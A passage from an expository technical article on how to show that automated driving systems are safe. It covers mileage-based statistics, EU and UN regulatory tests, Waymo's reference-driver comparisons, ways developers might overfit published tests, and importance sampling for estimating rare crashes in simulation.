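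A fleet counts every crash that involves one of its cars, whereas the table counts each human crash once, however many vehicles were involved. The National Safety Council (NSC) reproduces NHTSA's estimate that 10,945,000 vehicles were involved in police-reported crashes in 2024. That is 332 involvements per 100 million vehicle miles. An ADS fleet that drove exactly like the average human would therefore seem 77% worse if its involvements were compared with the human crash rate of 188. Using involvements for both reduces the clean distance from 1.6 million miles to 0.9 million.

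The required distance also depends on which roads and vehicles are included in the comparison. At the rates NHTSA projects for 2025, a fleet would need to drive 188 million miles without a death to show that it matches drivers in New Mexico, and 526 million to show that it matches those in Massachusetts. NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024* gives a death rate of 28 per 100 million miles for motorcyclists and 1.05 for people in passenger cars. Leaving motorcycles out of the 2024 figures lowers the overall death rate from 1.19 to about 1.01, which increases the required distance by 18%.

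The assumption that crashes are independent is doubtful for a fleet in which every car runs the same policy. A new kind of road sign, or a power cut that turns off the traffic lights, could cause several crashes in one day. If crashes come in clusters of three on average, a record of n miles without a crash limits the rate of clusters to 3/n and the rate of crashes to 9/n, so every distance in the table for a crash-free record triples.

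An outsider who wants to calculate U also needs n. American developers must report crashes but not the miles they drive, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* points out, and Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund.)

### The RAND study

This kind of calculation became well known in 2016, when Kalra and Paddock applied it to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND. Google's fleet, then 55 vehicles, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015. That was too little to support any conclusion about injuries or deaths, so Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles would be enough.

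Kalra and Paddock's most quoted figure is 275 million miles without a death, which would show with 95% confidence that the death rate was no higher than the 2013 rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. At 50% confidence, which they note the car industry sometimes uses for components, their formula gives 64 million miles, and at 99% it gives 423 million.

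They called this a lower bound, since real cars will sometimes be in fatal crashes. To estimate a death rate of 1.09 to within 20% either way, a fleet would have to record about 96 deaths, which takes 8.8 billion miles. Showing that an ADS is better than human drivers takes even longer if the improvement is modest. The distance is

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842)/(h − λ))²

where λ is the ADS's true rate. The constant 1.645 limits the chance of passing a system that is no better than human to 5%, and 0.842 gives a system that really is better an 80% chance of passing. For a system with 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, the answer is 11 billion miles, or 518 years for the fleet of 100 cars. The gap h − λ is squared in the denominator, so small improvements are far harder to demonstrate. An improvement of 5% would take 215 billion miles.

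Measuring the rates of less severe events takes much less driving. Detecting a 20% improvement would take 161 million miles for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes. These distances looked impractical in 2016, but Waymo's 200 million driverless miles now exceed both, though not the minimum for deaths.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting the cars on sale. The conclusion holds for deaths. If anything, they understated the miles needed, as they acknowledged, because they treated the human rate, h, as a known constant. In fact it is uncertain, since police records miss 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes by one estimate they cite. It also changes over time. The American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and later NHTSA figures show it rising to 1.38 in 2021 and then dropping to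 1.10 in 2025. An ADS with a steady 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles would have been better than human drivers in 2021 and worse in 2025. The human rate may still be falling. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* puts it at 1.02 for the first half of 2026, against 1.05 for the same months of 2025.

A more lenient policy would shorten the test. Kalra and Paddock mention a "non-inferiority" test, which allows the ADS to be slightly worse than human drivers. If regulators would accept up to 10% more deaths and the system actually had 20% fewer, the formula gives 5 billion miles instead of 11 billion, which is still too many to drive before deployment.

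### A number in European law

The British and United Nations rules set no crash rate, but the European Union gives a figure. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles that work in a predefined area, drive a fixed route between hubs or park themselves in designated car parks. It defines "unreasonable risk" as an overall risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The manufacturer must set acceptance criteria, meaning the level of remaining risk at which it will consider the system safe enough.

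A footnote to this requirement suggests 10^−7 fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. The regulation is binding in every member state, but the footnote says only that this "indicative" figure "could be considered" when such systems enter the market. A manufacturer may use another measure or method if it can show that the result is free of unreasonable risk. The footnote is from the text adopted in 2022. The Commission has since amended the regulation, so a manufacturer would have to check the current consolidated version, dated 24 March 2026, before relying on the footnote.

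At an average speed of 25 miles per hour, the figure equals 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, a little over a third of the American rate. To show compliance from driving alone, a fleet would need to drive 30 million hours without a death. At the same speed, that is 750 million miles, which would take RAND's hundred cars 34 years.

Because the target is per hour, it is also stricter for faster services. A system with 0.3 deaths per 100 million miles would meet it at 25 miles per hour but exceed it by 80% at 60, even though the risk per mile is the same. Time spent in traffic jams also makes the target easier to meet.

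Voluntary guidance from the Commission's Joint Research Centre weakens the number further. Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, call the footnote "merely one example" and say that a manufacturer may choose deaths per kilometre or per trip, or even a qualitative criterion. They suggest deriving a threshold from the human service that the ADS would replace, such as buses for an automated shuttle or taxis for a robotaxi. Where the data are too coarse, the manufacturer can propose expert judgement to the approval authority.

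This flexibility is reasonable because a single figure for all of Europe's buses, coaches, lorries and cars is a poor guide to the risk of a shuttle that crosses a hospital car park at walking pace. Ciuffo and colleagues also warn that aggregate data do not isolate competent and careful drivers, and that the people in fatal accidents are not typical of such drivers. They say a manufacturer could compensate by choosing a more ambitious threshold. But the manufacturer then selects the comparable service, the data, the measure and the threshold, and two authorities could accept different levels of risk for the same vehicle. The European rule offers a candidate for h but does not require its use, which limits the rule as a verifiable standard.

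### When the software changes

All these distances apply only if the system stays the same while it drives them. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes a mailing-list discussion of the RAND study in which Lorenzo Strigini, who works on software reliability, says that the inference requires "invariance" in the system and in how people use it, including the surroundings and the pattern of driving. Retraining the network violates this condition, as does opening a service in a snowier city.

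Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and its developer releases a new policy every six weeks. Each version then drives 24 million miles. That is enough to test the rate of injury crashes, but even with no deaths, the upper bound on the death rate would be 12.5 per 100 million miles, eleven times the human average. If every release resets the count to zero, no version will drive far enough to show that it causes fewer deaths than human drivers do, however many miles the company accumulates across versions.

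Pooling the miles from all versions has the opposite fault, because the result is an average over software that is mostly no longer in use. Suppose the old policy drove 300 million miles without a death and the new one has driven 10 million, also without a death. The pooled upper bound is 0.97 deaths per 100 million miles, and the fleet passes. Yet a new policy with ten times the human death rate would have a 33% chance of driving its 10 million miles without a death.

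A compromise is to give old miles a weight w between 0 and 1, so that U = 3/(n_new + w × n_old), but the value of w still needs a justification. Engineers can look for one by running both versions on the same recordings and finding where their outputs differ. If the policies behave alike in 99% of driving, the old record is still evidence for that part, and the developer can concentrate its tests on the rest. When changed situations make up a share d of ordinary driving, m crash-free miles in those situations limit their contribution to the overall crash rate to 3d/m. With d at 1%, 2.7 million crash-free miles in the changed situations would give the same limit as 272 million crash-free miles of ordinary driving.

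Comparing two versions' outputs on recorded driving works best when the system has separate modules and the developer has altered only one. Retraining an end-to-end policy can change every weight, so the outputs may differ slightly everywhere, and somebody has to decide how large a difference counts as a change. A recording also cannot show how other drivers would have responded to the new behaviour. The changes that most affect deaths may occur in situations so rare that neither version was recorded in them.

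### Counting evidence other than miles

The RAND figures apply to someone who knows nothing about a car except how far it has driven. A developer also has design reviews, track tests and simulations, and Bayesian statistics can combine these with the mileage. The analyst begins with a prior, a probability distribution that describes how likely each crash rate is before the car is driven. Each crash-free mile then makes high crash rates less probable, with the highest rates losing the largest share of their probability.

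An exponential prior with mean 1/b is a convenient choice. After n crash-free miles the 95% upper bound becomes 3/(b + n), just as if the fleet had driven b extra miles. If the developer expects half the human death rate, b is 182 million miles, and the fleet needs only another 90 million to pass. The prior then supplies two thirds of the evidence. Part of that reflects the developer's belief about the mean, but part comes from the shape of the curve, which the analyst probably chose to make the algebra easy.

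Conservative Bayesian inference, a method that Bev Littlewood, Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues have developed, avoids the second of these assumptions. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as being 90% confident that the death rate is no higher than some engineering goal ε. Many distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. For a clean record, this worst case puts all of the confidence, θ, exactly at ε and all of the doubt, 1 − θ, just above the limit h. The confidence that the rate is at most h after n miles is then at least

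θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−hn))

and it reaches 95% when n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ)/(h − ε). Take h as 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles and ε as a tenth of that.

| Confidence in the engineering goal before driving | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 297 million |
| 80% | 157 million |
| 90% | 75 million |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who starts out 90% confident can reach 95% with little more than a quarter of the miles in the simple calculation, while one who starts at 50% needs more miles than that calculation requires. If a death occurred, the table's figures would no longer hold. The worst case would then place the assessor's initial confidence at a rate of zero, and the death would rule that rate out. To continue, the assessor would also have to state a belief about the lowest rate any real system could achieve.

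The table also illustrates the main objection to Bayesian arguments, which is that the result depends mostly on the prior. Raising θ from 80% to 90% cuts the required driving by 82 million miles, and at 95% no driving is required. No road test can confirm θ without being long enough to make the prior unnecessary. The developer usually knows the most about the system and also gains the most from a high θ. Defenders of the method can answer that the RAND calculation also involves a judgement, because it gives no weight to design and testing, and that a stated prior can at least be challenged.

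We can use the same approach to calculate how much more driving a software update requires. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the old version meets the goal ε, and 90% confident that the new version is no worse. Both statements hold with a probability of at least 0.95 + 0.90 − 1, or 85%. By the formula above, the new version must drive 122 million miles without a death to bring the confidence in h back to 95%. Better evidence about what the update changed would reduce this mileage, and if the assessor were 100% confident that the new version is no worse, no extra driving would be needed.

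An outsider can check everything in this arithmetic except the value of θ. A regulator could set θ for each type of evidence, or make developers publish the required distance for a range of values, so that a sceptic can look up the distance for θ = 50%. It could also compare developers' claims with results, for instance by counting how many of the releases they rated at 90% later met their goals. Such a count might become informative within a few years for injury crashes, but for deaths there would be too few events, the same problem that made the prior necessary.

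## Testing in scenarios against a model driver

Hundreds of millions of miles are too many to drive before approval, and nearly all of them would be uneventful. In a scenario test, engineers create a dangerous situation on a track or in a simulator, let the ADS respond, and check whether it did as well as an attentive human could. They can examine far more conflicts this way than a fleet would meet by chance. However, the test doesn't produce a crash rate, because the engineers choose how often each situation occurs, and that may differ from how often it occurs in real traffic.

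*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains that ISO 34502, the international standard for this kind of testing, offers two ways to set the target. One is an upper limit on how often the ADS may behave hazardously, which again requires counting hours or miles. The other is a reference driver, whose simulated reactions determine which crashes the ADS must prevent.

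### From a sentence to a test run

PEGASUS, a German research project on automated motorway driving, described scenarios at three levels. A functional scenario is a sentence in ordinary language, such as "a slower car in the next lane moves in ahead of the ADS". A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters, each with a range. A concrete scenario has one value from each range, so a computer or a track crew can run it. For this cut-in, the last two levels might look like this.

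| Parameter | Range in the logical scenario | Value in one concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the ADS | 60–130 km/h | 108 km/h (30 m/s) |
| Speed of the other car | 40–110 km/h | 72 km/h (20 m/s) |
| Sideways speed of the other car | 0.3–2 m/s | 1 m/s |
| Gap when the move becomes noticeable | 5–60 m | 25 m |

Testing every combination of ten values for each of these four parameters takes 10,000 runs. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which governs automated lane-keeping systems, also lists lane width, slope, road grip, lighting, weather and the size of the other vehicle. Engineers call the resulting growth in the number of runs the "parameter explosion", and Kusano and colleagues consider it worse in cities than on motorways because road users there can act in more ways.

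Parameters also simplify the event. A real driver may drift towards the lane marking, hesitate, and then swing across, but a scenario with a single sideways speed reduces this to a steady glide. An ADS could handle every glide in the range and still misread the hesitation. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024) is devoted to how to choose the parameters and how not to.

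### Where scenarios come from and what they cover

In their guidance on the European rules, Ciuffo and colleagues divide the sources of scenarios into knowledge and data. Experts produce knowledge-based scenarios by going through the ODD and the system's design and asking what could go wrong. Data-based scenarios come from recorded driving, crash reports and near-crashes.

Each source of scenarios has gaps. Crash reports describe conflicts that a human driver failed to resolve, so they omit situations that people handle easily but a network might not, such as a picture of a cyclist on the back of a van. Recorded traffic contains few dangerous situations. Experts can list only the situations they can imagine, although the ODD limits how many they need to consider. For example, testers of a motorway system can ignore zebra crossings, but not a pedestrian who has climbed out of a broken-down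 car.

Ciuffo and colleagues recommend combining the sources. The manufacturer lists separate descriptors for the road, the weather, the other road users and their manoeuvres, then generates every combination. Twenty road layouts, fifteen manoeuvres and ten kinds of weather give 3,000 scenarios, including some that nobody would have thought of. When a recording contains something the lists don't cover, the manufacturer adds a descriptor and generates the combinations again.

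A manufacturer that reports 100% coverage may mean only that it has run every scenario on its own list. Nobody can calculate what share of all possible road situations the list covers, because nobody knows the total. A more informative figure is the share of newly recorded conflicts that fit a scenario already on the list.

Engineers can estimate how often conflicts will be of a type missing from their recordings. The statistician I. J. Good published a method in 1953, crediting the idea to Alan Turing, that estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If engineers sort 1,000 recorded conflicts into types and 30 types occur only once, they can expect about 3% of future conflicts to be of a new type. The estimate depends on how finely they divide the types, and it holds only for the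 same roads and habits. It also doesn't measure how dangerous the missing types are. If the ADS crashed in every conflict of a new type, that 3% could account for most of its crashes.

Kusano and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, say that after more than ten years of road testing, the company's library has converged on a representative set of scenarios for its ODD. An outsider could test this claim by collecting new conflicts from the same streets and counting how many the library already contains. European guidance calls only for "sufficient" coverage. It gives no method for turning the combined descriptors into a definite catalogue, and it lets the manufacturer choose the descriptors. Two manufacturers with the same ODD could therefore both claim sufficient coverage with quite different tests.

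### The model drivers in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 applies on roads that have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists, at up to 130 km/h. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls it the first global regulation for approving an ADS. An approved system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An annex describes two simulated drivers used to determine which collisions are preventable, and applies them to three conflicts: a car that cuts in, a car that moves out of the lane to reveal an obstacle, and a car ahead that brakes hard.

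The older of the two could be called the fixed-delay model. In a cut-in it works as follows:

1. It ignores the other car until that car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, since drivers normally wander that much.
2. It takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
3. It brakes only if the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, is below 2 seconds.
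4. Its braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s², and stays there.

In the example, the ADS closes on the other car at 10 m/s. The model driver covers 11.5 metres of the gap during its 1.15 seconds of delay. While the braking builds up, it covers another 5.54 metres and the closing speed falls to 7.72 m/s. Braking at full strength removes the remaining closing speed over 7.72²/(2 × 7.6), or about 3.93 metres. The model driver therefore needs a gap of 21.0 metres when the other car leaves its normal zone. With 25 metres, it avoids the crash by 4 metres. With 14 metres, it has barely begun to brake when it hits the other car at 9.6 m/s (35 km/h), so the crash is unpreventable by this standard.

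For track tests, the regulation also grades the difficulty of preventable cases. A case is "difficult" if braking at less than 5 m/s² would not be enough. In the example, the difficult cases have gaps between 21.0 and about 23.4 metres, if the braking builds up at the same rate. A tester who tried gaps of 15, 20, 25 and 30 metres would miss them.

The other simulated driver, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts whether the two cars' paths will cross as soon as the other car moves sideways, rather than after 0.375 metres of drift. If the paths will cross, it compares the gap between the cars with a safe and an unsafe distance, and brakes harder the closer the gap is to the unsafe one. ("Fuzzy" refers to this sliding scale.) It brakes at up to 4 m/s² as a precaution and up to 6 m/s² in an emergency, after a delay of 0.75 seconds. In the example, it starts braking almost 0.8 seconds before the fixed-delay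 model.

The main text of the regulation contains yet another test. The ADS must avoid the crash if the other car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds and the time to collision is greater than

v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

at the moment when its front wheel is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. Here v is the closing speed in m/s, so the limit in the example is 1.18 seconds. The formula allows the ADS 0.35 seconds to react and then assumes that it brakes at 6 m/s². The table applies all three tests, assuming a lane 3.5 metres wide and a car 1.9 metres wide that starts from the middle of its lane.

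| Gap | Fixed-delay model | Fuzzy model | Rule in the main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | avoids the crash | avoids the crash | ADS must avoid it |
| 20 m | crashes at 3.8 m/s | avoids the crash | ADS must avoid it |
| 14 m | crashes at 9.6 m/s | crashes at about 2 m/s | no duty to avoid it |

At a gap of 20 metres, the fixed-delay model would excuse a crash that the rule forbids. The rule prevails because the annex is only guidance. But the model can also be the stricter test. If the other car moves sideways at half the speed and the gap is 24 metres, the model avoids the crash, but the rule does not require the system to avoid it because the time to collision at the lane marking is 0.95 seconds.

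Anyone can repeat these tests, which is their great advantage. The regulation gives every constant, and code for the fuzzy model is freely available, so a manufacturer, an approval authority and a critic who run the same cut-in through the same model will get the same result. But the tests are narrow. Both model drivers can only brake, while a person might swerve, and neither covers junctions, cyclists or pedestrians. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157* lists a July 2021 paper in which the associations of carmakers and suppliers raised concerns about the proposed performance model.

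### Waymo's driver who never looks away

Waymo needed a model for city streets, where conflicts are more varied. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes the company's tests of its system against a simulated "reference agent". A later version, NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), represents a sober driver who is always looking at the danger when it arises. Kusano and colleagues point out that no such driver exists, because everyone sometimes glances at the controls or reaches for something.

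A comparison with NIEON begins when another road user does something surprising. The simulated human takes over at the speed and position that the ADS had at that moment. According to Waymo (2022), the simulated human responds quickly to a sudden surprise, such as the car ahead braking hard, and more slowly to a danger that develops gradually. The simulation tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the response with the best outcome. Waymo then compares the simulated human's collisions and risk of serious injury with those of its own system.

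Keeping the best of three responses favours the model driver, since a real driver has to choose without knowing the outcome. Partly for this reason, Waymo requires its system to perform comparably to or better than NIEON in each group of scenarios, rather than in every run. It groups the scenarios by type of conflict and by who else is involved, so that good results with cars can't hide bad results with cyclists. Good results can still hide a bad one within the same group, and the verdict depends on how Waymo defines the groups.

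Waymo uses the comparison to help decide whether new software is ready to drive without a human. The test has to finish within several weeks, so most of it takes place in simulation. Much of the simulation is built from sensor data recorded on a test track. Other tests cover sensor failures. The scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur, and Kusano and colleagues say the aim is not to estimate a crash rate.

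Because the model driver starts at the same speed as the ADS, the comparison cannot detect a system that drives too fast for the street. In the earlier example of the child who runs out 10 metres ahead, an ADS travelling at 30 miles per hour cannot stop in time. NIEON also starts at 30 and hits the child, so the ADS passes. A careful driver might already have slowed down after seeing a ball roll into the road. The comparison therefore sets a high standard for reacting to danger but doesn't test how well the ADS avoids it. An ADS that beats NIEON in every conflict could still be worse than the best human drivers, because their main skill may be avoiding conflicts.

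### The reconstructed crashes in Chandler

In 2021 Waymo published simulations of human drivers' fatal crashes between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where it ran its driverless taxis. *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, describes a census of these crashes. Waymo reconstructed 72 of them, according to Axios' *Waymo study* (2021), and replaced a human driver with its own system.

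Comparing the system with the people in those crashes is a weak test, because every crash was fatal and the sample leaves out drivers who met the same kind of conflict and avoided a fatal crash. Almost any competent driver would compare well with the drivers who remain. Waymo therefore repeated the exercise with NIEON as the comparator and released the results in 2022. The engineering society SAE published the paper, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026), in April 2026.

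The study covers crashes in which the simulated driver has to respond to someone else's sudden action, but excludes those in which another vehicle hits the driver from behind. A conflict arose in 16 simulations.

| | Waymo's system | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented, out of 16 | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in the risk of serious injury | 93% | 84% |

NIEON made five of its six remaining collisions less severe. Waymo's system left 7% of the original risk of serious injury, less than half the 16% that NIEON left. Scanlon and colleagues report that the system also did better than NIEON when they compared the events one by one.

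The system's lead over NIEON in collisions prevented is only two events. If the system never did worse than NIEON, their results differed in exactly two conflicts, and the system prevented the collision in both. If the two were equally good drivers, that would happen by chance a quarter of the time. The injury figures are more informative because they also reflect how hard the cars hit, but they depend on a model that converts a simulated impact into a probability of injury.

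Waymo designed the human model, ran the simulations, supplied the system and wrote the paper. The results are also out of date, since the company has changed its software many times since 2022 and now drives in many more places than Chandler. The method is still useful, because another organisation could take the same police records, reconstruct the crashes itself and run a different company's system against the same model.

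### Whether the models drive like careful people

Passing such a test shows that an ADS drives as well as a careful human only if the model driver does too. The survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) separates the two qualities that regulators ask for, interpreting "careful" as noticing risk in good time and "competent" as driving well once the situation is critical. It also warns that a driver who is too careful holds up traffic.

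Olleja and colleagues compared the two driver models in Regulation 157 with human drivers. They took 38 cut-ins from the SHRP2 recordings of volunteers' driving. In each one, the driver had braked and narrowly avoided a crash. They reconstructed both cars' movements from the video and removed the driver's reaction, so that the car continued at a constant speed. Without any reaction, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash. They then let each model control the car and compared when it braked with when the human had.

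The fixed-delay model braked later than the human in 27 of the 34 events in which it reacted. Its median lag behind the human was 0.5 seconds, and it crashed in three events that the human drivers had survived. In all three, the other car moved sideways quickly. The model's delay is 1.15 seconds whether the other car moves across slowly or quickly, while people seem to react faster when the situation is more urgent. The fuzzy model had no crashes and braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events, with a median lead of 0.7 seconds. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the human, and once it braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

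The sample favours the humans slightly because it leaves out crashes. In a near-crash the driver, by definition, avoided crashing, so the models could only match the humans' record or do worse. Crashes that a model would have avoided are missing, but only three of the 685 events from which the sample was drawn were crashes, so including them would have changed little. The models could still do better than the humans on braking times, which are a separate measure.

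The drivers may also not have been competent and careful. Two thirds were under 35, and they weren't selected for skill, although the researchers excluded those who got into the conflict because they were distracted. Olleja and colleagues think the group was closer to average, or somewhat worse. If so, the result is more damaging for the fixed-delay model, which reacted more slowly than these drivers even though it is supposed to represent a better one. The fuzzy model's early braking becomes easier to defend, since careful drivers should brake earlier than average ones, though they probably shouldn't brake for a car two lanes away.

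A model that reacts too late makes the test too easy, so an ADS can pass despite crashing where a careful person would not, while one that reacts too early makes it too hard, sometimes requiring more than any person could do. Suppose a car drifts slightly, as cars do, and two seconds later swerves across. The fuzzy model has been braking since the drift, so it avoids the crash, and the test classes the crash as one a human could have prevented. Too strict a test can encourage bad driving, because a developer can meet the standard by making the ADS brake at every wobble in the next lane, which is unpleasant for passengers and risky for the cars behind. Olleja and colleagues conclude that both models need substantial improvement before regulators rely on them, and suggest adding a measure of urgency such as the other car's sideways speed.

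NIEON already takes urgency into account, and Waymo fitted it to recordings of near-crashes in which the driver was watching the conflict. Kusano and colleagues support its use as a benchmark by noting that it removed 84% of the serious-injury risk in the Chandler crashes. This is evidence that the model is good at avoiding crashes, not that attentive people respond as it does. They also acknowledge that applying the model to some scenarios requires expert judgement. Its results are therefore harder to reproduce than those from Regulation 157, which an outsider can check with a calculator. The regulation's model drivers represent people poorly, though, and NIEON probably represents them better. People outside Waymo would have to repeat for NIEON the work that Olleja and colleagues did for cut-ins, and do so for each type of conflict in a city.

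Tests against even a perfect model driver would assess only a small part of driving. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) criticises scenario tests for concentrating on avoiding collisions and proposes scoring behaviour as a whole, with criteria that a regulator could also apply after deployment. This would catch close passes of cyclists, which comparison with a model driver misses, though assessors could again disagree about how close is too close.

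### When developers know the test

Developers can prepare for a published test, most crudely by cheating. In 2015 American regulators exposed Volkswagen diesel cars whose software recognised the laboratory emissions test and reduced emissions during it. A learned policy could learn to behave similarly without anyone intending it. If its training includes many runs against the foam cars used on test tracks, the network may learn to brake for foam cars in particular. Regulation 157 also allows ordinary production cars as targets, which makes this easier to detect.

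More often, the developer keeps training until the system passes. Suppose the catalogue contains 500 concrete scenarios and the policy fails 20 of them. The developer adds those 20 to the training data and retrains, and the policy then passes all 500. This result doesn't show whether the policy has learned to handle cut-ins in general or only at gaps of exactly 20 and 25 metres. Standard scenarios do save money. Zenzic (2022), a British body for self-driving technology, chose cut-in and cut-out tests for a rating scheme partly because Regulation 157 and the consumer programme Euro NCAP already use them, which reduces the burden on manufacturers. A uniform set, like the one in China's new standard, also makes systems comparable. But the more often developers test on the same scenarios, the less a pass shows about how their systems would handle others.

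Regulation 157 fixes the kinds of test but not the values used in them. The approval authority chooses the speeds, gaps and other values, must include difficult and unavoidable cases if the scenario has any, and may add tests of its own. The requirements apply to every combination of values within the system's limits, so the manufacturer cannot object that it prepared for 25 metres and not for 22. The authority records the values it used so that somebody else can repeat the test later.

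If the authority draws the values at random, the result also gives a statistical limit on how often the ADS fails. If the ADS fails in a share p of the scenario's range, its chance of passing k independent random runs is (1 − p)^k. For p = 1% and k = 299 this is 5%, so an ADS that passes 299 random runs has a failure share below 1%, with 95% confidence. The calculation is the same as for miles without a crash, but the percentage refers to the range the authority drew from, and real traffic may be concentrated in the easy or the hard part of that range.

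Retesting weakens the claim. A system that fails in exactly 1% of the range has a 5% chance of passing, but if its developer may try ten times with small changes between attempts, the chance that it passes at least once rises to 40%. The authority can limit the number of attempts or require a longer run without failures after each failed attempt. It also has to draw new values each time, because the old ones may now be in the training data.

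Random values protect against a policy that has memorised particular runs, but a developer can still train on every possible cut-in and neglect scenarios missing from the catalogue, such as a cyclist falling off. The authority therefore also needs hidden scenarios, drawn for instance from recent crash reports, whose type the developer does not know before the test. The developer's best preparation is then to train broadly, as the authority wants. But secrecy makes the test harder for outsiders to verify. A manufacturer that fails may suspect that the scenario was unreasonable, and a competitor may suspect that somebody leaked it.

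An authority can reduce this conflict by keeping the scenarios secret only until the test is over. It could publish a digital fingerprint of the scenario file before the test and the file itself afterwards. Anyone could then confirm that the authority had not changed the scenarios to suit the manufacturer, and run them through the reference model to check the pass mark. Each published set becomes training material, so the authority would need to keep producing new ones. It would also need a simulator, because a track crew cannot stage 299 random cut-ins for every software release, let alone 299 of every other type of traffic conflict. Regulation 157 lets manufacturers use simulation as supporting evidence if they show that its results agree with physical tests, but they must still carry out the physical tests that the regulation prescribes.

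## Estimating rare crashes in simulation

Unlike scenario tests, a simulator can provide a crash rate, as long as its traffic produces each situation about as often as real traffic does. The ADS drives many simulated trips, and the share that end in a crash is an estimate of its crash rate. Estimating a probability by running random trials and counting the outcomes is called Monte Carlo estimation.

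Simulating whole trips also accounts for a car's tendency to get into danger, which a comparison with a model driver leaves out. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates this tendency, which includes lingering in another driver's blind spot, from the car's reactions to danger. Simulated trips include the extra crashes that lingering causes.

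### How many trips a plain estimate needs

Suppose each trip has a probability p of ending in a crash. In n independent trips there will be about np crashes, and this count typically varies by about √(np), so the relative error of the estimated crash rate is about 1/√(np). To be 95% confident of coming within 20% of the true rate, a tester needs 1.96/√(np) = 0.2, which gives np ≈ 96, or roughly 100/p trips. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 96 deaths comes from the same formula, which also applies to simulated trips.

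If one ten-minute trip in 100,000 ends in a crash, the tester needs 9.6 million trips, or 1.6 million hours of driving. A thousand simulators running at real-time speed would take 67 days, and a developer that releases new software every six weeks would have replaced the policy by then. Nearly all the computing time would go to trips without a crash.

### Making danger common, then correcting for it

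Importance sampling shortens the test by making dangerous events more frequent in the simulator than on the road and then counting each crash for less. If P(x) is the probability of a sequence of events x in ordinary traffic and q(x) is its probability in the altered simulator, the estimate after n trips is

p̂ = (1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where I is 1 for a trip that ends in a crash and 0 for any other. The ratio P/q is the weight of the crash.

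Suppose another car cuts in abruptly on one trip in 10,000, the ADS crashes in a tenth of those cut-ins, and it never crashes otherwise. Its true rate is one crash in 100,000 trips. The tester makes the simulator produce the abrupt cut-in on half of all trips and weights each crash by the cut-in's real frequency divided by its simulated frequency, 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 2,000 trips there will be about 1,000 abrupt cut-ins and 100 crashes, which count as 100 × 0.0002 = 0.02 of a crash. Dividing by 2,000 trips gives the true rate of one in 100,000.

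| | Ordinary traffic | Altered traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Trips with an abrupt cut-in | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Trips needed for an estimate within 20% | 9.6 million | about 1,800 |
| Crashes in those trips | 96 | about 91 |

The correction works only for events that the simulator produces. Suppose that on two trips in 100,000 a pedestrian runs out from behind a van and the ADS always hits them, which raises its true crash rate from one to three in 100,000 trips. If the simulator has no such pedestrians, the estimate stays at one in 100,000, and simulating more trips only narrows the margin of error around the wrong number.

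A failure that the simulator produces too rarely is harder to notice. Suppose the running pedestrian appears on one altered trip in a million, which gives the crash a weight of 20. If 500 testers each run 2,000 trips, about 499 will never see the pedestrian and will report one crash in 100,000 trips. The other will see the pedestrian once and report about one crash in 100 trips. The average of the 500 reports is exactly right, so the method is unbiased, but almost every report is too low by a factor of three.

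A tester can limit the weights by running some trips in ordinary, unaltered traffic. If a tenth of the trips are ordinary, no crash can have a weight above 10. But those ordinary trips would produce the running pedestrian only about once in every 500,000 trips of the whole test, so the tester loses much of the time saved.

### Searching for the most likely crash

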